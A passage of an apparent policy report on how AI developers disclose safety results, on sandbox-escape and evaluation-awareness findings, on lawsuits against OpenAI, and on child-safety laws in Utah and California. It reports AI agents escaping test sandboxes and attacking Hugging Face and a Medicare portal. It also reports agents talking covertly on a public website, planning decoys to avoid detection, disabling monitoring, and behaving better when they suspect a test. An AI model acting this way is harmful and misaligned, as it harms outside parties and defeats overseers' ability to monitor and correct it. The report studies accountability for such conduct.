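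Most people would have learned of this from headlines such as the one on Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. "Fewer" is fair as a comparison with Mythos 5. To find out whether it is also fair as a comparison with Opus 5.5, and whether 3.1% is right at all, a reader would need to know:

- how many scenarios Anthropic ran, how often it ran each one, and how much they resembled one another
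- how the testers weakened the sandbox, and what they told the model about its limits
- whether a failed attempt counted, or only a successful one
- who or what scored the transcripts, and how often a second scorer disagreed
- which version of the model Anthropic tested, and with which safeguards
- whether all three models faced the same scenarios and instructions
- whether Anthropic ran other versions of the test, and what they showed
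- what rate would have been too high

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. An outsider who repeated the test on Fable and got a different rate couldn't be sure whether Anthropic's figure was wrong or the safeguards had changed the result.

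The number of scenarios determines how precise the percentage is. For illustration, suppose the model went outside the sandbox in 5 of 160 scenarios, or in 31 of 1,000. Both give 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, is 1.3% to 7.1% for 5 in 160 and 2.2% to 4.4% for 31 in 1,000. A reader who sees only "3.1%" can't tell whether the true rate could plausibly be 7%.

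Neither sample would show that Mythos 5.2 is better behaved than Opus 5.5. With 1,000 scenarios per model, the two rates would give 31 and 33 breaches, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 10. Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 percentage points. The evidence of improvement over Mythos 5 is much stronger. Even with 160 scenarios, Mythos 5's rate of 39% would have an interval of about 32% to 47%, far above any plausible rate for Mythos 5.2.

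These calculations treat every scenario as independent. If the 160 scenarios were ten variations on each of 16 situations, the model might behave the same way in all ten variations, and the true uncertainty would be larger. So readers need a description of the scenarios as well as the total number.

A reader with all of this information would still need a standard for judging the rate. Mowshowitz (2026) raises this problem about biology in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the system card. Anthropic had teams work on difficult biological tasks with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, although no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know what higher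 number would have changed that conclusion. Without that number, a reader who can check the measurement still can't check the decision based on it.

An outside evaluator's statement can fill some of these gaps if it covers the claim in question. METR (2026) contributed a summary to the Mythos 5.2 system card, but it covered the model's ability to do AI research, not the sandbox. METR relied on access through a programming interface and on information from Anthropic, which is closer to the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four Assurance Levels than to the others. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed these arrangements at the top of the summary, so readers can decide how much weight to give it.

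### When the model suspects a test

Even if Anthropic published every scenario, transcript and scoring rule, and outsiders repeated the test and got 3.1% again, they might not know how often Mythos 5.2 would leave a weakened sandbox in ordinary use. The result would show how often it does so during a test, but the model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This doesn't prove that the model acted differently as a result, and the institute's tests were not Anthropic's sandbox scenarios. But if a model nearly always suspects a test, testers have few chances to see how it behaves when it doesn't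 suspect one.

Anthropic tried to measure something closer to the effect by using tools that read a model's internal states to find cases in which awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) credits Anthropic for these measurements but complains that the system card contains almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Readers need this information most, because if the model makes different choices but no safer ones, the 3.1% could still be a good guide to real use.

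Outsiders have produced a little evidence on the direction, because Fable 5.2 is available to everyone. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a test that tempts models to cheat and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

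This work took a couple of days and tested a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls it "very tentative." But it suggests that test results could make the newer model look safer than it is. If suspicion reduced the sandbox rate by the same factor, and the model suspected a test in every scenario, the rate without suspicion would be about 15%. Nobody has shown that the rate is that high, but the published 3.1% doesn't rule it out.

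Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing the rate separately for scenarios in which the model showed no sign of suspicion. If there were 1,000 scenarios, for example, and 4% were like that, this rate would be based on only 40. If the model stayed inside the sandbox in all 40, a true rate above about 7% would be unlikely. That would be reassuring, though the 40 might be unusual in other ways, such as being too simple to give the model much reason to leave the sandbox.

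A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results more than bad ones. In July 2026, a UK government test asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the testers had left the model connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. They found that the model often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as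 important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Even people with far more access than the public can disagree about what test results mean. Anthropic and the British institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. The confidential panel in the NeurIPS proposal would have the same difficulty, because the secret prompts wouldn't show it how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

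The problem may get harder. Testers often learn from a model's chain of thought that it suspects something, but the British institute's researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought, compared with the company's earlier models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators so independent evaluators can follow the trend. Readers would then at least know when a model's written reasoning had stopped being good evidence of what it suspects.

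### Which claims outsiders can check

Outsiders can check claims about what the published documents say. Anyone can read a company's safety framework to see whether it contains a threshold, or compare two versions to see whether a promise was weakened. It is harder to establish whether the company kept a promise, but a framework and a system card are sometimes enough to raise a serious question, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has done with OpenAI.

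Outsiders can also check many claims about a released model, as peralice's experiment shows. This works best for claims that a model can do something, because one good demonstration is enough. Ho's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* compiled the public evidence on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A claim that a model can't do something is much harder to confirm, since a more skilled tester might succeed where others failed.

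Readers can test a company's reasoning without seeing its data if the company sets that reasoning out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August in redacted form, divides its case about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A reader can accept some of the claims, reject others and see whether the conclusion still holds. Readers can also use outside evidence. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger one of its autonomy categories, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He could make that argument without secret documents, but the estimate itself depended on inside information given to METR.

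Outsiders can't use public documents to verify claims that rest on secret tests, unreleased models or private logs. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, and rated the incident "low severity." To confirm that rating, a reader would need to know which files the model read and what it could have done with them.

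Incident counts are especially hard to verify, even for the company. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Outsiders reading the July announcement could not have known the count was wrong. Staff found the missing transcripts in August because they were gathering material to share with the evaluator METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

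## Has disclosure made companies answer for their conduct?

An outsider who finds a flaw in a company's safety claims can't fine the company or order it to do anything. Publication makes a company answer for its conduct only if the company states a promise, someone notices that it broke the promise, an authority can act on the breach, and the company then changes its conduct or pays a penalty.

OpenAI is the best test so far of whether disclosure makes companies answer for their conduct. In 2026 the Midas Project twice accused it of breaking its own published policies, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and Florida and California sued OpenAI partly over what it had told the public.

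### The missing risk tiers

The first accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group saw no sign of those safeguards. OpenAI answered that it needed them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that this one didn't. But it called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm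 nor deny that it was investigating.

In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its official framework under SB 53. The document divides severe risk into four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It defines three tiers of danger for each category except harmful manipulation. A model in the second tier for loss of control, for example, can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought.

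The Midas Project compared this framework with the system cards that OpenAI released afterwards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the cards assigned a tier in any category. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new framework explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

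Whether this broke SB 53 depends on what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI wrote that it uses the tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable," but in a later passage it wrote, without that qualification, that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting the remaining risk. It also promised to publish "details" of its assessments, but not the tiers specifically. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers and kept them private, which would be hard to call a breach of the framework, or never assigned any, which would be a breach unless assigning them was impracticable.

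The omission hardly matters for cyberattacks, because the top tier has almost the same definition as the "Critical" rating that OpenAI published for Astra under the older framework. That framework has no counterpart for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. SB 53 requires a published summary of any assessment of that risk, so OpenAI's position looks weakest on loss of control. Readers can't work out Astra's tier from OpenAI's report that the model was harder to monitor, though the company could argue that this report covered the subject in substance.

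A small nonprofit was able to find this discrepancy only because OpenAI's documents were public. It couldn't take the matter further, because only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53. The state does not appear to have acted publicly on either accusation. If a court counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million for the three releases.

### Who learned what about the Hugging Face breach

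In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and hacked Hugging Face. The public learned about it in stages over about two months, and some of the most damaging facts came from people outside the company.

A September 9 letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes nearly 20,000 posts that researchers found on an abandoned German website. The posts came from AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about this by June and cut off the agents' access. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, asked why the company had not disclosed such incidents.

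The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of July 11. Hugging Face reported an intrusion the following week, and on July 21 OpenAI announced that its own unreleased models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) describes a report that Hugging Face did not learn who was responsible until then. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

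In early August, OpenAI staff told a security conference in Las Vegas that the models had worked together through message boards. The company published a technical report on August 26. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. OpenAI also gave information to the safety groups METR and Redwood for an independent investigation. But according to Senator Blumenthal's letter, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the data to a single week.

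No disclosure rule required OpenAI to tell the public any of this. California's position was that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under that law, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no one reported either.

The breach arguably fell under the law's one category that requires no injury, which covers models that deceive their own developer. OpenAI's agents coordinated to avoid detection, and some planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. The state evidently read the category more narrowly, and any report would have been confidential anyway. The Carnegie study that Ziosi contributed to concluded in November that California must ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

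On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor for potential serious incidents while models are still being trained or evaluated, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the posts on the German website, which was public, or an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems.

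OpenAI had several possible motives for requesting more regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, who thinks such rules could be a "moat" that protects established companies from smaller competitors, though he adds that the protections may also be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar point about smaller companies in 2025, when it warned Governor Newsom that early-stage teams often can't absorb compliance costs. The proposal, as the two journalists describe it, was about monitoring and security and would not have made incident reports public.

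### California's case against OpenAI

By then, fifteen state attorneys general had written to OpenAI to demand that it preserve its documents, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California, which was not among them, announced a formal investigation in August. It served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

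California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. Bonta makes his allegations on "information and belief," and no court has ruled on them.

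In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI put the public at risk by testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew, or should have known, they could escape. California could win on that claim even if OpenAI had never published anything about safety.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived users and the public by repeatedly assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. He says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks and, by its own account, learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

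OpenAI had published assurances of this kind two months before the breach. In its May framework, it wrote that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress is outgoing network traffic) and that it continuously monitors its environments. A reader in May would have had good reason to think that a model under test couldn't reach the internet. OpenAI could respond that these passages are about protecting models from thieves and disloyal staff, not about containing the models, and that "by default" allows for exceptions.

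Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts," and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, OpenAI gave him material it had already published in place of the records the state demanded.

Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the two counts covered the same kind of event, OpenAI had told the public about fewer than a quarter of them.

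The two figures may not cover the same kind of event. One published case could combine dozens of escapes by agents working together, and an agent can misbehave without escaping anyone's control. Some of the 80 may have been trivial or come to light after mid-October. A published definition, with a count for each level of severity, would have settled the question. The public knows the higher figure only because an investigator obtained it and put it in a lawsuit.

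OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since July that included detailed technical reports, independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising misaligned behaviour, and said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI did publish a good deal after July, but the state alleges that the company left out too much and that its earlier assurances were wrong.

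### Florida, the FTC and Australia

Florida had sued five months earlier over dangers that affect ordinary users much more directly. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state filed suit on June 1 against five OpenAI companies and Altman personally, seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and, against OpenAI, fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

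The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot encouraged self-harm and violence, and that the company collected children's data without meaningful parental oversight. Parents who believed the assurance would have seen less reason to supervise their children's conversations. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* notes that the free version also has no real age verification. OpenAI said it was adding safeguards for minors.

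Florida also relies on OpenAI's 2023 promise to give 20% of its computing power over four years to a new team working on controlling AI that becomes smarter than humans. The state alleges that the team got 1% to 2%, on older and weaker chips, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. This is the clearest match between a promise and an alleged breach in any of these disputes, because OpenAI promised a specific figure. But the announcement didn't let outsiders check how much computing power the team received, so evidence of a breach had to come from inside the company.

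The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). It is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it didn't have to wait for Congress to pass an AI law. Published safety claims are an obvious place to look for deception, and internal documents can show whether those claims were true.

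When an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, the Australian government needed private notice more than publication, but it did not hear about the breach until September. Until then, the officials responsible for the portal couldn't check what the agent had done or warn anyone it had affected. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable." SB 53 would not have helped the officials even if it had covered the breach, since it does not require California to tell a foreign government. A law could fix this by requiring developers to tell the owner of any system their models enter, within days and before any public announcement.

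### Whether liability makes companies say less

Both states are using OpenAI's own words against it. In response, some companies that publish safety claims may decide to publish less, or to make their claims too vague to be held to.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its test models will escape next year. If it has promised that no test model can reach the internet, an escape would cost it $50 million in penalties, so the promise has an expected cost of $5 million. A promise to restrict access "where practicable" may have an expected cost close to zero. Unless customers or regulators reward the clearer promise, the company's lawyers will choose the vaguer one.

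OpenAI's documents are at least consistent with this. The 2023 promise of 20% was very clear. In the May 2026 framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may" ask outside experts for help, that it applies mitigations "as appropriate," and that its tiers for loss of control are largely "exploratory." Some of this vagueness reflects real uncertainty, since no one knows how to measure loss of control well. OpenAI also says the older Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond legal requirements. Because OpenAI named a different document as its official framework, the state may not be able to use SB 53 to penalise it for breaking some of its stronger commitments.

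Admissions create a similar problem. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cites a later research paper in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. He could not have cited the same findings against a rival that had kept them quiet. This gives some support to Pusateri's complaint that California singled OpenAI out, though the attack on Hugging Face would have attracted investigators anyway.

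Companies also face legal risk when they don't disclose dangers. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks, a user, alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would cause depression and psychosis in some people and released it "without a single warning to consumers." A company that published nothing about such dangers would avoid claims that it had misled people, but would be more exposed to claims like this one. OpenAI also kept publishing incidents after California had opened its investigation, so fear of liability did not stop it from disclosing them.

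SB 53's good-faith exemption does little to reassure companies, because it doesn't apply to the older consumer laws that both states are using. Legislators could reduce the incentive to stay quiet by lowering penalties for incidents that companies report promptly and fully, while keeping the full penalty for false reassurance. They could also prescribe what a framework must contain, such as a stated tier for every model in every category. Companies couldn't use the phrase "where practicable" to avoid that duty, and it would have been clear whether the Midas Project's accusation was correct.

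### What publication added

OpenAI has changed some of its behaviour, though no authority in these disputes has yet penalised it. In August it paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security, and it told California that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that in late September the company decided not to release a newer Astra model, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization." By then OpenAI faced a hacked company, a state investigation, hostile press coverage and letters from politicians, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A developer might also withhold such a model simply because it was dangerous. Between those two decisions, on September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging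 that it was harder to monitor than earlier models.

Victims and their families have sometimes changed companies' conduct faster than disclosure documents have. In 2025 a family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. That September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI's board about the deaths of several young users, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). They were then reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, which gave them unusual leverage. Later that month, before Newsom had signed SB 53, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by what OpenAI had done since the family's suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

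This route to accountability starts only after someone has died. A mass shooting at a high school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, came months after OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning." OpenAI did not tell the authorities. Families sued, and Altman apologised and said the company should have alerted the police, according to Gizmodo. If OpenAI had published a rule on when it contacts the police, critics could have objected to it beforehand or checked afterwards whether staff had followed it.

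Subpoenas and press reports revealed information that OpenAI had not volunteered. The state obtained the figure of more than 80, and The New York Times reported the limits on the independent investigation. Blumenthal's questions drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, press reports, METR's findings and the work of independent researchers. His letter is a fair example of how publication usually helps, because an official with no inside access can compare what a company admits with what others discover and ask about the differences.

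Mandatory documents have done the least so far to hold companies to account. SB 53 supplied the framework for the Midas Project's second accusation, but it did not reveal the Hugging Face breach, and the lawsuits cite older laws. Voluntary statements have done much more, both as promises that prosecutors could quote and as evidence of what went wrong. Accountability therefore depends on what companies choose to say, and it could weaken if the lawsuits lead them to say less.

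The best evidence for requiring publication comes from incidents with no outside victim. Hugging Face could detect a break-in to its own systems, and a bereaved family knows about the death. But when agents inside OpenAI switched off the company's monitoring, nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed. The public found out because OpenAI chose to report it, and five weeks later the report was evidence in California's lawsuit.

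## Do parents and other users act on what they are told?

Parents who want to know whether a chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old depend on what the company publishes, what reviewers have found and what the child is willing to show them. Unlike an attorney general, they can't subpoena the company's records if they doubt its account of the product.

### What a parent can find out today

Parents have to decide whether to allow a chatbot, which one to allow, and how closely to supervise it. Comparing failure rates helps them choose one. But parents who are considering forbidding all chatbots need to know how often even the safest one fails with children, and parents who rely on parental controls need to know whether those controls work.

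Parents can already read a company's policies, check the age rating in the app store, look for a review by a group such as Common Sense Media, or try the chatbot themselves. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, explains in *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* why trying it isn't enough. A film is the same for every viewer, but a chatbot that seems ordinary when a parent tries it can behave very differently with the child.

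Age ratings can also fail parents who act on them, if the ratings are too lenient. The institute describes a 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a Texas teenager known as J.F. His parents had used Apple's controls to limit him to apps rated 12+ or lower. Character.AI was rated 12+ at the time, so he could download it at 15 without their knowledge. When his behaviour changed, they checked his phone and found nothing. Months passed before they discovered the chatbot, which the suit alleges was encouraging him to harm himself.

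Companies have much better evidence. OpenAI's systems flagged more than 300 messages about self-harm from Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. According to his family's complaint, the systems never stopped a conversation and his parents received no alert. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week express suicidal intent. The institute says no other major AI company has published as much, but the figure doesn't separate minors from adults.

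The institute wants companies to report every quarter which risks to minors they have found, how often those risks occur, what safeguards are in place, and how well the safeguards work. Information on how well the safeguards work would be the most useful, provided that companies reported it in a form parents could interpret. Parents might not realize that if a chatbot handles 99% of conversations about self-harm properly, a distressed teenager who has 50 such conversations has a 39% chance of at least one going wrong, assuming that failures are independent. At 99.9%, the chance is about 5%.

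### Utah's child protection plan

Utah's HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), would have required large frontier developers that ran a popular chatbot to publish a child protection plan and follow it. The plan would have had to describe "in detail" how the company assessed and reduced risks to minors, used outside assessors and responded to incidents. Republican state representative Doug Fiefia sponsored the bill, which also included parallel rules on catastrophic risk much like those in SB 53.

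The company would also have published summaries of its child-safety assessments and their results before putting a new or substantially modified model into the chatbot. These summaries would probably have helped parents more than the plan, because they would have shown how the product performed rather than what the company intended to do. But the bill prescribed no standard test, so different companies' results might not have been comparable.

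Companies would have had 15 days to report a child safety incident to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. An incident meant behaviour toward a minor that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. The state could have kept these reports confidential. The office's yearly report to legislators would have contained only anonymised totals, so parents might have learned how many incidents there were but not which chatbots were responsible.

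The bill's false-statement rule covered misleading omissions as well as statements. Penalties would have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the child-safety duties applied only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model, and only to chatbots with at least a million monthly users. A smaller company's companion app would have been exempt, even if most of its users were teenagers.

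### The White House dispute

A Utah House committee voted 8 to 0 on January 27, 2026, to recommend HB 286 (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo saying the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it considered "unfixable" and contrary to its AI agenda (White House, *Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026).

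Axios' *Scoop* reported that White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over two weeks, urging him not to move the bill forward. A source told Axios that the officials had offered no specific changes that would make the bill acceptable. The memo contained no legal argument either.

The bill had stalled before the memo arrived. The House put it on hold on February 5, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* (2026), a page from a bill-tracking service, though the private talks may have begun by then. Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* that House Speaker Mike Schultz later said he could understand the administration's concerns about states legislating on national security. Those concerns apply to the half of the bill on catastrophic risk, but it is hard to see how a plan for protecting teenagers from a chatbot affects national security.

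ParentsRISE!, a group of parents who have lost children to online harms, asked Utah's leaders to advance the bill and called it "the bare minimum." The session ended on March 6 without the bill passing, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. Fiefia's second bill would have regulated companion chatbots directly, for instance by requiring hourly reminders to minors that they weren't talking to a person. Schultz had promised to move it forward, and the House passed it 68 to 1. The Senate rejected it 12 to 15 on March 5, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026).

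Some conservatives support disclosure about child safety despite the White House's opposition. The America First Policy Institute recommends quarterly reports that would reveal more than HB 286 did. *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), from the office of Senator Curtis, a Utah Republican, outlines a federal bill that would require yearly independent audits of chatbot providers' child safety and make providers publish some information about their practices.

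### What Adam's Law makes public

California chose a different design in SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 along with other bills on children's use of the internet (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*).

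SB 1119 regulates the product more than it informs parents. It covers companion chatbots, which California defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. From July 1, 2027, a child's account must start with push notifications off, long-term memory of past conversations mostly disabled, and limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child or discouraging the child from confiding in an adult.

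California's law, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires a company that admits children to publish a child safety policy with a "high-level description" of its protections. The company must also carry out a risk assessment, including a summary of its test results, before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. It must document the assessment but does not have to publish it, whereas Utah's bill would have given parents a summary of the test results.

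Companies must have their first independent audit by January 1, 2029, or before they first release a chatbot if that is later, and another every two years. They also need an audit before any major change that increases the risk to children. Within 90 days of receiving the auditor's report, they must post a high-level summary of the results. Parents will probably have to wait about two years to read the first summary. The Attorney General gets a somewhat fuller summary and can request the full report for cause, but must keep the report confidential.

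The statute contains two versions of the audit section. The shorter one should apply because AB 1405, a bill on registering AI auditors, became law on September 9 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It omits the longer version's rules on auditors' independence, presumably because AB 1405 deals with auditors separately. Both versions have the same dates and the same split between public and confidential material.

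An earlier draft of the law would have given outsiders more information. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the April version required the Attorney General to publish a yearly report summarising each audit. It also let qualified researchers study the audit data and let the public read summaries of incidents that people had reported to each company. The enacted law includes none of these provisions. Few parents would have read the reports and summaries themselves, but rating bodies and journalists could have used them to compare companies.

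The California Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 1119*, records a complaint from the American Innovators Network that the bill imposed disproportionate costs on startups. The final law gives companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue more time, with no audit required until 2032. They still have to follow the design rules and publish a policy.

An older California law, SB 243, requires companies to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting July 1, 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. Parents may find this number hard to interpret. Suppose one chatbot refers 50,000 of its 10 million users and another refers 10,000 of its 1 million. The second has twice the referral rate, but a larger share of its users may be in distress, or it may be better at detecting distress.

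| | Utah HB 286 (failed) | California SB 1119 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large frontier developers whose chatbots have at least 1 million monthly users | Most providers of companion chatbots; smaller ones need no audit until 2032 |
| Policy on protecting children | Public, "in detail" | Public, high-level |
| Results of the company's tests | Public summary before release | In the company's files |
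| Independent audit | Not required | From 2029; public summary, confidential report |
| Incidents | Reported to the state within 15 days; anonymised yearly totals | No duty to report to the state; the Attorney General must open a complaints channel by 2028 |
| Limits on the product | None | Default settings, time limits and rules on harmful responses |

### What labels have changed in other markets

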